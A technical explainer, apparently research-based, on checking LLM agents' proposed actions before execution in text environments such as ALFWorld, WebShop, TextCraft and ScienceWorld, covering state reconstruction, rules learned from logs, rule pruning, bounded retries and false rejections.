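# Checking an LLM agent's actions before execution in text environments: rejection, bounded retries and fallback

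## What an infeasible action is and where a check can stop it

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by reading a description of its situation, writing an action as a line of text, and reading the result before writing the next action. Researchers build and compare many of these agents in text environments, which are simulated worlds or interfaces that describe their state in words and accept typed commands. Agents regularly write commands that the environment will not carry out, such as picking up an object from a shelf they have not walked to or clicking a button that the current page does not have. A program between the agent and the environment can catch some of these commands before they run, return them to the model with a reason, and request a different command, up to a fixed number of times.

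### The agent loop in a household task

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the loop with a transcript from its simulated home. The agent stands in a bathroom with the task "put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin". The first observation lists fixtures including a countertop, two sink basins, a bathtub basin and six drawers, but no cloth. The agent goes to drawer 5, opens it, finds a candle and closes it again. On the countertop it sees two cloths. It takes one, walks to a sink basin, cleans the cloth, walks to the bathtub basin and puts the cloth in. The run takes nine commands.

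The simulator keeps a complete list of facts, for example that the player is at the microwave, a mug is inside it, and the microwave is closed. Each command is valid only under certain conditions. In this state, "open microwave" is valid, and running it replaces the fact "closed" with "open". The agent doesn't see this list, only the result of its last command and whatever its current location reveals. Researchers call this partial observability. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the situation in the standard way, as a partially observable Markov decision process. This consists of a set of hidden states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for which observation each state produces.

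An infeasible action is one that the environment rejects or does not recognise in its current state. Whether an action is feasible therefore depends on the state. For example, "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1" works when the agent is at the sink holding the cloth, but fails when the agent is still at the countertop. The agent has to infer the state from what it has read so far, so a sensible command can fail because of something the agent has not yet seen.

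### Four text environments

Most work on checking actions uses a handful of simulators. ALFWorld is a text version of a household robotics benchmark, with six types of task, such as cleaning, heating or cooling an object and putting it somewhere. ScienceWorld (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) sets 30 tasks from elementary school science in a house with ten locations. Its 25 kinds of action and roughly 200 kinds of object allow about 200,000 combinations at each step, but only a small fraction of these are meaningful.

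WebShop is a mock online shop with more than 1.1 million real products. *WebShop* (2022) lists the type of page for each action, with searches starting from the search page and purchases from an item page. TextCraft, from *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), is a text game based on Minecraft recipes in which the agent can get an item, craft an item or look at its inventory. Its test tasks need recipes nested two to four levels deep. *Multi²* (2026) reproduces a task in which one recipe turns six blackstone into six blackstone wall, so an agent that has collected only five blackstone cannot use that recipe.

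### Infeasible, unhelpful and forbidden actions

An agent can make a mistake without doing anything infeasible. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) gives an example from ALFWorld in which gemma-2-9b, a small open model, has to put a clean cloth on the countertop but may pick up a hand towel instead. The simulator carries out the command. The action is feasible but unhelpful, so a feasibility check should allow it.

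Other actions are feasible but forbidden. For example, a user may tell a shopping agent to ask before buying anything. The shop will process a purchase even if the agent didn't ask, because its software has no record of the user's rule. Company policies and access permissions work the same way. Words like "prohibited" can blur the distinction. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) uses actions that the external environment strictly prohibits to mean illegal moves in games. The game engine rejects those moves, so they are infeasible in the sense used here.

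The distinction matters because the evidence for each fault comes from a different source. The environment immediately accepts or rejects each action, so a log of past runs contains thousands of examples already labelled as feasible or infeasible. It may not be clear whether an action helped until the task ends. A log of refusals doesn't include forbidden actions that the environment executed. Wen and colleagues therefore count an action as invalid only if the environment explicitly rejects it, and leave wasteful but executable actions to other measures, such as the success rate and the number of steps.

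### What a refusal looks like, and what it leaves out

They label actions by matching exact strings in the observation. An action counts as refused if the observation is "Nothing happens." in ALFWorld, is "Invalid action!" in WebShop, or begins with "Could not" in TextCraft. For TextCraft, they also check for observations that begin with "Got" or "Crafted", which indicate success, so that they don't label malformed commands as valid.

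These strings are weak evidence that an action was infeasible. ALFWorld gives the same two-word reply whether the agent misspelled an object, wrote an ungrammatical command or stood in the wrong place. According to Shridhar and colleagues, it also gives this reply to actions that leave the state unchanged, so a label based on the reply can mark a harmless command as infeasible. The WebShop string is partly an artefact of the experiment, because Wen and colleagues wrote a wrapper that converts every invalid click or search to that message and stores the detailed reason separately. Someone who runs WebShop through different software may have to look for different text.

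Some replies fit neither label, so a labelling scheme needs a rule for them. For example, if a ScienceWorld agent types "take apple" in a room with one apple on a table and another in a bowl, the simulator returns a numbered list of the apples to choose from.

A refusal also applies only to the environment that issued it. ALFWorld exists both as a text game and as a 3D simulation of the same rooms. The text version accepts some placements that the 3D version rejects because of size, such as a large pot in a microwave. A checker trained on the text version would learn nothing about size, which it would need only if it were moved to the 3D version.

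### Why infeasible actions matter

Each refused action wastes a step, and benchmarks cap the number of steps. Wen and colleagues allow 50 in ALFWorld, 40 in TextCraft and 15 in WebShop, where three refused clicks use up a fifth of the limit. Agents waste more steps when they repeat refused actions. *ReAct* (2022), which introduced a widely used way of prompting agents to alternate reasoning and acting, includes a transcript in which an agent tries to clean a knife at a sink it has not gone to. The environment returns "Nothing happens." and the agent issues the same commands again.

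According to Shridhar and colleagues, this happens because the reply contains no useful feedback, so an agent that always picks its most likely command tends to produce the same one again. After a refusal, their own agent, a small trained network that predates today's LLM agents, drew up five alternative commands and tried them in order until one worked. Without these retries, its success rate in the text game fell from 40% to 19% in familiar rooms and from 37% to 22% in unfamiliar ones. However, each alternative ran in the environment itself, which is acceptable in a simulator but might not be in a live shop.

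The most quoted figure comes from the Kaggle GameArena chess competition, where Lou and colleagues report that 78% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses came from illegal moves rather than bad strategy. Because this is a share of lost games, it can't be used to work out how often the model made an illegal move, and the model is a small one from 2025. Newer models fail less: *Think Once, Act Fast* (Lai, Li and Liu, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 94% and 96% of two sets of ALFWorld tasks, and on 100% and 82% of two sets of TextCraft tasks. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached 55% on the harder TextCraft set. However, the agents in that paper receive a set of candidate actions at every step, which makes the tasks easier, and success rates don't show how many of an agent's actions were rejected.

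ALFWorld is also forgiving because its instructions name the kind of object and the destination. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around constraints that the instruction leaves out. In its example, the agent is told to "clear the workbench". The bench has a mug that the agent can lift, a 50 kg cable spool that it cannot, and a coffee stain that needs a cloth. A capable model fetches the cloth and recruits a second agent for the spool. Weaker models try to lift the spool alone, repeat the attempt after an explicit error message, and declare the task done.

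The benchmark has 1,500 scenarios and 16,592 tasks in seven categories, and its simulator enforces hidden constraints. Every object has a weight, every agent has a load limit, and some actions are available only while the agent holds the right tool, such as "clean" while it holds the cloth. Agents have to explore to find out where objects are and what they weigh. Across 15 models, success falls from 85–96% on tasks whose instructions fully specify the action to 29–53% on tasks where feasibility depends on state that the instruction does not mention.

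The headline result of 29–53% overstates the effect of a single hidden feasibility condition. It comes from one category, compound collaboration, which combines missing tools, load limits and coordination between agents in a single task. The sample task, "cooperatively repair the malfunctioning television", also mentions the cooperation. When only one kind of constraint is hidden, the ten models classed as frontier-scale score much higher, with 73–90% when they must notice that they need a tool and 78–93% when they must notice that an object is too heavy for one agent. Strong models therefore handle one unstated condition fairly well but do worse when a long task combines several.

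Adding information to the prompt does not reliably prevent infeasible actions. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B the complete state of the GroundAct environment, its success on tool tasks rose from 56% to 84%, since it no longer had to search for the tool. But on tasks with objects too heavy for one agent, its success fell from 65% to 43%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra facts obscuring the one that mattered. A separate checker could compare the object's weight with the limit every time. GroundAct did not test such a checker, so these results are only a reason to try one.

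### Lists of legal actions

Older text agents mostly avoided the problem by picking from a list of legal commands supplied by the game engine. Wang and colleagues found that the agents they tried in ScienceWorld "frequently generate plausible but invalid actions", and all but two of those agents relied on the simulator's list of valid ones. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) still uses such a list in its ALFWorld prompt, which inserts the available actions at every turn and tells the model to answer with one of them exactly.

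Checking an action against a list like that is trivial, but producing the list takes software with access to both the full state and the rules. Shridhar and colleagues had such software for their text game but not for the 3D version. Their agents trained on the list quickly overfitted, did not learn the preconditions of actions, and scored zero in the 3D rooms. Filling in command templates with every object in sight was no better, because some scenes produced thousands of commands per step. Lou and colleagues removed the "Available Moves" hints from their games, reasoning that in many real settings an agent has to work out from feedback which actions are legal.

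A prompt can also appear to list the legal actions when it only lists templates for them. The ScienceWorld prompt in *State2State* (2026) introduces entries such as "open OBJ" as the actions the agent may take. These entries give the agent the vocabulary for its actions, but the agent still has to find out whether, for example, a particular cupboard can be opened now.

### The procedure from proposal to execution

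Without a list, the checker needs another source of knowledge, such as rules learned from earlier refusals. Wen and colleagues place it between the model's proposal and the environment. Applied to the bathroom task, with the agent holding the cloth at the countertop, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Propose. The model writes "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1".
2. Check. The checker compares the proposal with what the run so far has revealed about the state, and finds that the agent has not gone to the sink. Had it found no objection, the action would go straight to step 6.
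3. Reject with feedback. The checker blocks the command and returns a reason and a suggestion, here to go to the sink first. If the environment would in fact have executed the command, this is a false rejection, and nothing in the environment's replies will expose it.
4. Re-sample. The model proposes another action in the same state, this time "go to sinkbasin 1", and the checker examines that one. Checking and re-sampling repeat until the checker accepts a proposal or the system reaches its attempt limit, K. Wen and colleagues set K to 5.
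5. Fall back. If the limit arrives with no accepted action, the system does something fixed in advance. In their design it uses the last proposal despite the rejection.
6. Execute. The environment runs the action and returns a new observation. It may still refuse, and when the checker had accepted the action, that refusal is a false acceptance.

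## Reconstructing the state from text so that an action can be checked

To reject "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1", a checker needs a record showing that the agent is at the countertop. Like the agent, a realistic checker has no access to the simulator's list of facts, so it has to build this record from the observations. A feasibility rule can test only what is in the record, so a wrong or missing entry can make a correct rule reject a feasible action or accept an infeasible one.

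### Records built by fixed code

Wen and colleagues use ordinary code to rebuild the record before every action. The code uses only the history of the run, and the same history always gives the same record. They call the record a scene graph in all three environments, although only the ALFWorld version is a graph of places and objects.

In ALFWorld, the code takes the list of reachable places from the first observation and marks the containers among them as unexplored. After a successful "go to", it updates the agent's position and links the two places. It adds any objects listed after "you see" in an observation. After a successful "take" or "put", it moves the object to its new place. The rules then use a short summary of the target item, the reachable places, the items seen in each place, the item in the agent's hand and the agent's position. In the bathroom task, taking the cloth moves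 "cloth 1" from the countertop to the hand, but the agent's position stays at the countertop until a "go to" succeeds, so the rules can reject the cleaning command.

The WebShop record describes the current page (its type, the search query, the product and the selected options), the items the agent can click, and a short history of visited products and invalid actions. The rules that Wen and colleagues kept need only the page type, which shows whether a search is legal, and the list of clickable items, which shows whether a requested button exists.

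TextCraft prints its recipes in the task description, so the code can read the goal, the recipes and the craftable items at the start. The code updates the inventory when the agent asks to see it and after each successful "get" or "craft". A rule can use these counts to reject a recipe when the agent has too few of an ingredient. The record also has an "inventory_known" flag, and the prompt that asks a language model to write the rules includes an instruction not to assume exact counts while this flag is false.

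Fixed code fails when the text departs from the patterns it expects. Wen and colleagues' prompts contain two examples of this risk. One prompt accepts both "You move the X to the Y" and "You put the X in/on the Y" as proof that the agent has put an object down. Code that recognised only one of these sentences would still record the object as held after seeing the other, and a rule against picking things up with a full hand would then block every later "take". In the second example, a TextCraft recipe makes sticks from "2 planks", but the agent in the accompanying run crafts them from "2 oak planks". A checker that required the names to match exactly would reject that command.

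The code repeats such a mistake whenever the same phrase appears, so replaying old runs will expose it when a rule blocks an action that had succeeded.

### Records written by a language model

ScienceWorld's text is harder to parse with fixed patterns. One flower pot in its greenhouse contains soil and "a unknown E plant in the adult stage with elliptical leaves", which gives a species, a life stage and a leaf shape in one phrase. *OntoGuard* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to translate each observation into predicates, short formal statements such as "this plant is in the adult stage". The predicates cover object properties, causal relations and life-cycle stages. A checker then compares the proposed action with these predicates and a set of rules.

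In the paper's example, the agent is studying plant genetics and its plants have not flowered yet. A ReAct agent without a checker takes "adult" to mean ready for harvest and tries to pick up a seed that does not exist. The checker blocks this action because the state contains no seed.

However, the parser is also a language model and could misread "adult" in the same way. The record would then contain a seed, and the checker would accept the action. A parser can also leave out an object or give one object different names at different steps. These errors may vary from run to run, so replaying a log once without errors is weaker evidence that the parser is reliable than it would be for fixed code. When Liu and colleagues tested the whole checker, it blocked about 15% of valid actions. They attribute this to gaps in the rules, but they did not measure parsing errors separately, so errors in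 the record may have caused some of the blocks.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm builds the state from the current observation alone and keeps earlier observations as plain text. An object that the agent saw two rooms ago is therefore missing from the state that the checker uses for physical conditions, but Wen and colleagues' code keeps such objects in the state.

Carrying facts forward creates a different problem if nothing removes the old ones. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, define the scene graph G at step t as

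G_t = f(o_t) ∪ G_{t−1},

where f(o_t) is the set of facts in the new observation and ∪ means that the new graph contains everything in either set. Taken literally, this formula never deletes anything. If the agent carried a mug from the fridge to the table, the graph would place the mug in both. Wen and colleagues avoid this by moving the object in the record after each successful "take" or "put".

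Fixed parsing code is safer when an environment's text is generated from a few templates, because its errors are repeatable and it needs no extra model call. An LLM parser makes more sense when the descriptions are too varied for hand-written patterns.

### When a fact is missing

A missing entry means something different in each environment. A WebShop page shows all its buttons, so a button missing from the list does not exist on that page. In ALFWorld, a cupboard with no entry is one the agent has not looked into, so it may contain anything.

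Zhou and colleagues print an ALFWorld record that distinguishes these cases. It lists 23 reachable places in a kitchen but gives the contents of only two. The fridge contains a lettuce, a mug and a potato. The microwave has an empty list, which means the agent looked inside and found nothing. The other 21 places have no list.

One of their learned rules for "take" loses this distinction. Its code looks up the list of items for the place named in the action. If there is no list, the code substitutes an empty one and reports that the object "is not present".

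Suppose that the agent in this kitchen puts down the cup it is holding and walks to countertop 1, where the environment reports a plate. If the program that builds the record misses that sentence because of an unexpected wording, the record has the agent's new position but no list for the countertop. The agent now proposes "take plate 1 from countertop 1", and the checker applies three rules:

1. The agent's hand must be empty. It is, so the action passes.
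2. The agent must be at countertop 1. It is, so the action passes again.
3. The plate must be on the list for countertop 1. There is no list, so the code uses an empty one and blocks the action.

The block is a false rejection. The rule's feedback is to check the items on countertop 1, which the agent has just done. If the program misses the sentence again, the checker will block the action again. In this example, the false rejection happens only because of a parsing mistake, since ALFWorld shows a place's visible contents when the agent arrives. In a game where an agent could start with items it had not yet looked at, the same code would block feasible actions even if it parsed all the text correctly.

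*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by treating each condition as true if the current evidence satisfies it, false if the evidence contradicts it, and unknown otherwise. The checker blocks an action if one of its conditions is false or a rule prohibits it, but an unknown condition does not block an action by itself. The ALFWorld version uses five conditions: the agent is at the target, the agent is holding the object, the agent's hands are empty, the object is at the target, and the target is open. In the countertop example, the plate's presence would be unknown, so the action would go ahead.

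This is a sensible default because wrongly accepting an action wastes a step but gives a refusal from the environment to learn from, while a wrongly rejected action is never tried and so provides no evidence.

Lee and colleagues saw an extreme case of such blocking when they rebuilt NeSyC, an agent that plans with learned logical rules, and ran it in a survival game called Mars. Faulty or overly strict rules often left it without a plan, and it did nothing on 5,325 of 6,326 turns. NeSyC revises its rules only after the environment rejects a command, so it could not learn from these idle turns. Bad rules caused this, rather than missing facts, but a checker that treats every missing fact as a violation could get stuck in the same way.

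Some actions call for a stricter default. Lee and colleagues also test their agent on repairing simulated factories, where a wrong repair wastes a turn. In their example, a machine has stopped and its supply store is empty. An old maintenance record suggests refilling the store, provided that no new material is arriving. The agent has not yet inspected the device that delivers the material, so it does not know whether this is true. The checker allows the inspection but does not treat the refill as justified until the inspection confirms that nothing is arriving. If the reading for the store or the delivery device later becomes unknown, the refill is no longer justified.

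### When a fact has gone out of date

A record can also be out of date. In ALFWorld, WebShop and TextCraft, the world changes only when the agent acts, so updating the record correctly after each action keeps it current. ScienceWorld also changes as time passes. In Liu and colleagues' greenhouse example, the plants move from the adult stage to the reproducing stage while the agent waits. A checker that still had the adult stage on record would wrongly reject an action that requires flowers.

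In systems with several users, the state can change while the model is still writing its next action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with 16 operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting access. In each trial, an agent reads the state and proposes a change, and another process may alter the data before the agent's change takes effect. The database would often carry out the agent's change anyway, so the study is more about unsafe actions than infeasible ones. But a feasibility checker must also determine whether a change since the last observation matters to the proposed action.

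An agent may read that a snapshot of some data has passed validation and is at version 17, and then want to promote it, meaning to make it the official copy. Three kinds of check can guard such an action. An any-change guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. A version guard blocks it if the version number of the relevant database row has changed. A condition guard rechecks whether the facts the action depends on still hold.

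| Change before the agent's write | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails; version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit field changes; version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A note appears in a separate log; version stays at 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Zheng and colleagues ran each of three guards on 3,520 scripted decisions in a PostgreSQL database. Without a guard, 45.5% of the decisions led to an unsafe write. All three guards reduced this to zero. In the 1,600 decisions where any change was harmless, the any-change guard blocked every decision, the version guard blocked 80% and the condition guard blocked none.

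The 80% figure depends on Zheng and colleagues' test design, because four in five of the harmless changes altered the version number. In a separate test, where 16 processes changed the data at random times, the version guard's unnecessary blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. A version check therefore causes few false rejections only when most changes to the relevant data affect the action.

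The timing of the check also matters. One design read the data, tested it in the application and then wrote the change as a separate step. When another process made a change between the test and the write, 45.5% of the design's decisions were unsafe, the same as with no guard. When the other process made changes at random times, at most 0.2% were unsafe, because the gap between the test and the write was short.

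Zheng and colleagues also collected 3,456 proposals from three small open models and replayed each one under every guard. When the guard used the version number that the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, but none did when it used the number that the software had stored when the agent read the data. One model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number matched the new version, and the guard let the write through. This is a reason to keep the state record in code rather than rely on the model to restate it.

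The condition guard depends on someone listing the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their lists did not cover, such as another job starting to use a file that the agent was about to delete. The condition guard missed all five in every trial. The version guard stopped the three that changed the row it monitored but missed the two that changed a different table.

These results apply only partly to text environments. The database guards can read the true state at the moment of the write, while a checker in ScienceWorld has only its record. The agent may have to use a step to look at a plant and find out whether it has flowered. A checker could apply Lee and colleagues' three values by resetting facts that change on their own, such as a plant's stage or a liquid's temperature, to unknown after a wait. Their factory agent already separates lasting facts from temporary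 ones. It keeps information from old maintenance logs about which store supplies each machine, but takes each machine's current status only from new observations.

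## Learning feasibility rules from logged actions

To use a state record, a checker also needs rules about what each action requires. Someone who knew the simulator well could write these rules by hand. Wen and colleagues instead have a language model write them from a log of past runs, then use an ordinary program to select which ones to keep. Their method doesn't require access to the simulator's code.

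### Writing candidate rules

The log comes from a ReAct agent running GPT-4o on 50 training tasks in each environment, none of which appear in the tests. Each entry contains an action, the observation and state record from just before it, and the observation that followed. An action counts as refused if the observation that followed matches a refusal string, and as executed otherwise.

The language model receives examples of executed and refused actions and must infer what distinguishes them. Suppose the log contains "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1" twice, refused when the agent was at the countertop and executed when it was at the sink. The agent held the cloth both times, so holding it can't explain the different results. The agent's position could explain them, but so could anything else that changed between the two attempts, such as a drawer the agent opened. Only further examples can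 rule out these other explanations.

The prompt specifies the form of each rule, "For action ..., if ..., the action will fail", followed by instructions for checking the condition in the record. Rules can state only conditions for failure. They must not be about particular items, so that the model writes one rule about cleaning rather than separate ones for cloths and mugs. The prompt also includes the rules written so far. The model must identify any that conflict with the examples, repair those if it can, and add new ones.

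Next, the model turns each rule into a Python function that takes the observation, the state record and the proposed action, and returns a verdict, an error message and a suggestion. The following illustrative function uses Wen and colleagues' data format for TextCraft. It leaves out the observation because it needs only the record.

```python
def enough_ingredients(state, action):
    if action["name"] != "craft" or not state["inventory_known"]:
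        return True, "", ""
    for need in action["args"]["inputs"]:
        held = state["inventory"].get(need["item"], 0)
        if held < need["count"]:
            message = f"You have {held} {need['item']} but need {need['count']}."
            suggestion = f"Obtain {need['count'] - held} more first."
            return False, message, suggestion
    return True, "", ""
```

The opening condition lets through every action that isn't a craft command, and every craft command issued before the agent's inventory is known. For the remaining craft commands, the function compares each ingredient in the command with the amount the agent holds. If an agent with five blackstone proposes "craft 6 blackstone wall using 6 blackstone", the function returns False, the message "You have 5 blackstone but need 6." and the suggestion "Obtain 1 more first." The function can safely treat an unlisted item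 as zero because it has already confirmed that the inventory is known.

The function relies on the ingredient list in the agent's command. If the agent wrote "craft 6 blackstone wall using 1 blackstone", the function would accept the command, but the environment would reject it. Catching that mistake requires another rule that compares the command with the recipe.

### Discarding and selecting rules

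A program then runs every candidate rule on the whole log and discards any that blocks even one executed action. For example, if the log contains one successful command with oak planks, the program discards a recipe rule that doesn't count oak planks as planks, even if the language model had labelled the rule as fitting every example.

The program repeatedly picks the surviving rule that blocks the most refused actions missed by the earlier picks. It stops when no remaining rule blocks any additional refused actions. The procedure also allows a cap on the number of rules.

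A small invented log from the bathroom task shows how this works. It contains seven refusals, and the language model has proposed four rules:

- **Full hand:** "take" fails if the agent is already holding something.
- **Wrong place:** "take", "open" and "put" fail if the agent is not at the place named in the command.
- **Distant drawer:** "open" fails if the target is a drawer and the agent is somewhere else.
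- **Not open:** "take" fails unless the place named in the command is open.

| Refused action | Agent's situation | Rules that block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. take cloth 2 from countertop 1 | At countertop 1, holding cloth 1 | Full hand, not open |
| 2. take candle 1 from drawer 5 | At countertop 1, holding cloth 1 | Full hand, wrong place, not open |
| 3. take candle 1 from drawer 5 | At sinkbasin 1, hand empty | Wrong place, not open |
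| 4. open drawer 5 | At countertop 1 | Wrong place, distant drawer |
| 5. open drawer 2 | At sinkbasin 1 | Wrong place, distant drawer |
| 6. put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1 | At sinkbasin 1, holding cloth 1 | Wrong place |
| 7. grab cloth 1 | At countertop 1, hand empty | None |

The log also contains a successful "take cloth 1 from countertop 1". A countertop cannot be open, so the "not open" rule would block this command. The program therefore discards the rule, although it covers three refusals.

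In the first round, "wrong place" covers five refusals and the other two rules cover two each, so the program picks "wrong place", leaving only refusals 1 and 7. In the second round, "full hand" covers refusal 1 and "distant drawer" covers neither, so the program picks "full hand". It then stops, because "distant drawer" doesn't cover refusal 7 either. Refusal 7 stays uncovered, so the finished checker would let "grab cloth 1" through again.

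Without a cap, this procedure covers every refusal that the surviving rules can cover, but it may keep more rules than necessary. Suppose rule A covers refusals 1 to 4, rule B covers 1, 2 and 5, and rule C covers 3, 4 and 6. The program picks A first and then has to add both B and C to cover 5 and 6, although B and C alone cover all six.

Dropping redundant rules lowers the risk of false rejections. The checker blocks an action if any rule rejects it, so each extra rule could wrongly block a valid action in a situation the log doesn't contain. A rule that covers no additional refusals adds this risk without any measured benefit.

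### What the logs produced

Wen and colleagues report these counts:

| Count | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed actions | 644 | 190 | 497 |
| Refused actions | 159 | 50 | 219 |
| Candidate rules | 17 | 8 | 7 |
| Rules that blocked no executed action | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Rules kept | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The environments refused about 20% of the agent's actions in ALFWorld, 21% in WebShop and 31% in TextCraft. Only two of the 32 candidate rules, both in ALFWorld, blocked an action that the environment had executed. Greedy selection removed another 19, so most of the rules removed were redundant rather than wrong. The paper doesn't report what share of the refusals the 11 remaining rules cover.

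The ALFWorld rules mainly check whether the agent's hand is free or full and whether the agent is in the right place to put, open or take something. The two WebShop rules are the page-type check for searches and the button check for clicks. The TextCraft rules check whether the number of items in a craft command matches a recipe and whether the agent has enough of each ingredient.

The language model drew on hints in its prompts as well as the log to find these rules. The WebShop prompt directs the model to causes such as the wrong type of page or a click on something that is not in the list of clickable items, and the two rules that survived match these causes. The TextCraft prompt points it to recipe validity and whether the inventory is sufficient. The ALFWorld prompt names no causes but instructs the model to use its knowledge of ALFWorld. These results are good evidence that a language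 model can turn a suspected cause into working code and that the code can be tested against a log. They are weaker evidence that the method would find the rules of an unfamiliar environment, where nobody could supply the hints.

### WALL-E: correcting a model's predictions

Much of this procedure, including some of the prompt wording, comes from *WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). In that system, a language model first predicts whether a proposed action will succeed. If a rule indicates that the action will fail, that result replaces the model's prediction. The agent then receives an explanation and revises its plan.

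The program therefore selects rules by a different measure. It compares the language model's predictions with what happened and collects the wrong ones. It then maximises

Σ y_j − λ Σ x_i,

where y_j is 1 if at least one selected rule corrects wrong prediction j, x_i is 1 if the program selects rule i, and λ is a small penalty for each rule. Because Zhou and colleagues set λ very low, a rule is worth keeping if it corrects even one more prediction. A rule that only repeats what the model already predicts correctly has no value and drops out.

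Suppose a log contains ten refused actions and the language model predicted eight of the refusals. WALL-E needs rules only for the other two. If someone used those rules as a standalone checker, without the language model's predictions, they might let the other eight actions through. Wen and colleagues' checker has no predictor, so it needs rules for all ten. WALL-E's rules may also need relearning if the language model changes, since another model would make different mistakes.

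The prompts ask only for conditions under which an action fails, so the rules can overturn the language model's wrong predictions of success but not its wrong predictions of failure. The rules therefore cannot prevent the rejection of a feasible action that the model predicts will fail.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method in Minecraft over ten rounds of three training tasks each. The rule set stopped changing after four rounds. On the test tasks, the rules from the first round corrected all of the model's wrong predictions about gathering and 91% of those about fighting. The final rules corrected 96% of those about mining and 87% of those about crafting.

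Some of these rules query an LLM when they run. The function that checks whether a tool suits a material asks GPT-4 and returns its answer. This lets a short rule cover hundreds of materials, but the answer could be wrong for a material that never appeared in the log. Wen and colleagues' TextCraft prompt avoids this risk by requiring rules that use only the state record and the action.

The filter also kept a rule that blocks all gathering when the light from the sky is below its maximum. Zhou and colleagues say that gathering at night often fails because of hostile creatures but sometimes succeeds, and that their method can't represent this. When outcomes are random and a filter discards a rule after one counterexample, the rules it keeps depend on the length of the log. If gathering at night worked 20% of the time, there would be about an 11% chance that ten logged attempts all failed,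 in which case the rule would survive and block every later attempt. Thirty attempts would almost certainly include a success, so the filter would discard a rule that was right 80% of the time.

### What WALL-E 2.0 changed

In WALL-E 2.0, Zhou and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of rules. They also added a graph of requirements learned from experience, for example that a table consumes two units of wood. The graph matters in the survival game Mars because some of its worlds change the recipes. One kept rule for making tools looks up the ingredients in the graph, but another gets them from a language model, which may well return the ordinary recipe.

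In Mars, the average reward was 3.8 when a language model predicted outcomes without any rules, 1.5 with all the unpruned rules, and 6.7 with the six rules that survived pruning. Limiting the set to five, three or one rules lowered the reward to 6.2, 5.7 and 4.3. Pruning removes both wrong and redundant rules, and the experiment did not separate their effects. The wrong rules probably caused most of the drop in reward without pruning, since a correct but redundant rule does not block valid actions.

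Some of the published rules still have faults. One ALFWorld rule blocks "go to" when the agent's hand is empty and it has already explored the destination without seeing the target item there. ALFWorld would execute that move, so the rule blocks an unhelpful action rather than an infeasible one. Wen and colleagues' filter would have removed the rule if the logs had contained a single visit of this kind.

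Other rules are too narrow. The 2024 set has one rule for "open", which requires the agent to be at the object it tries to open. The 2025 set has separate rules for fridges and drawers, so no published rule would reject an agent's proposal to open a cabinet from across the room.

The replay also tests only whether a rule blocks an action, not whether the rule's suggested fix is right. The 2025 rule for "heat" correctly blocks the command when the agent holds the food but isn't at the microwave, but it then suggests placing the food in the microwave before heating it. According to the 2024 rules, heating works only while the agent is holding the food, so an agent that followed this suggestion would get another refusal. Wen and colleagues' filter would miss the same mistake because it checks only whether the function blocks the action.

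### OntoGuard: rules from expert demonstrations

Liu and colleagues start from expert demonstrations of solved tasks, so they have no refusals to compare with the successes. From the 30 types of ScienceWorld task, they extract one set of rules about the order of actions and another about physical conditions.

To find ordering rules, their program looks at the five steps before each occurrence of a target action, such as opening the bee hive. For every possible earlier action β and target action α, it calculates

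P(β | α) = (times β appears in those windows) / (total number of steps in those windows).

If the result exceeds a threshold, β becomes a prerequisite of α. Actions that mostly appear at the start of many different tasks are exempt, so the agent can still explore.

This is the share of steps in the windows before α that are β, not the probability that β comes before α, as the notation suggests. Suppose that in ten demonstrations the expert waits exactly once in the five steps before opening the hive. Waiting then scores 10/50, or 0.2, although it preceded the target every time. If the expert waited three times in each window, the score would be 0.6. The measure gives higher scores to actions that the expert repeats, and a threshold above 0.2 would miss any prerequisite that the expert performs only once per window. Liu and colleagues do not give the threshold they used.

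The short window also misses prerequisites from much earlier in a task, and the expert takes about 130 steps on the genetics tasks. But at runtime, the checker accepts a prerequisite from any point in the agent's history, so an agent that waited once at the start would satisfy a rule about waiting before opening the hive, even if the plants still had no flowers.

The program learns physical rules by comparing the facts before and after each expert action and linking the action to any new facts. For example, if the expert waits and a plant enters its reproducing stage, the program can learn that this stage follows the adult stage. Other rules record which objects support which actions and what those actions do.

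Demonstrations don't include every object, so Liu and colleagues fill the gaps from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge that stores facts as triples, such as (knife, used for, cutting). When an object has no rule, a language model retrieves triples about it, and the system keeps the relevant ones. This works only if the simulator's rules match common sense, and it would produce wrong rules in a Mars world where trees yield iron.

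ConceptNet turned out to be enough to prevent most errors in ScienceWorld. On four tasks, Liu and colleagues varied the share of demonstrations they used and measured how many runs finished without an execution error and how many completed the task:

| Demonstrations used | Runs without an execution error | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (ConceptNet only) | 91.0% | 57.3% |
| 10% | 92.0% | 66.3% |
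| 50% | 92.3% | 78.7% |
| 100% | 92.0% | 85.8% |

Without a checker, a ReAct agent made no errors in 73.6% of runs and completed 56.8% of tasks. The physical rules from ConceptNet therefore account for nearly all of the reduction in errors but barely change task completion. The demonstrations mainly improve task completion, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ordering rules. This fits the distinction between infeasible and unhelpful actions. A ScienceWorld agent can open the bee hive before the plants flower, but it doesn't help, so a rule against it guides the agent through the task rather than checking feasibility.

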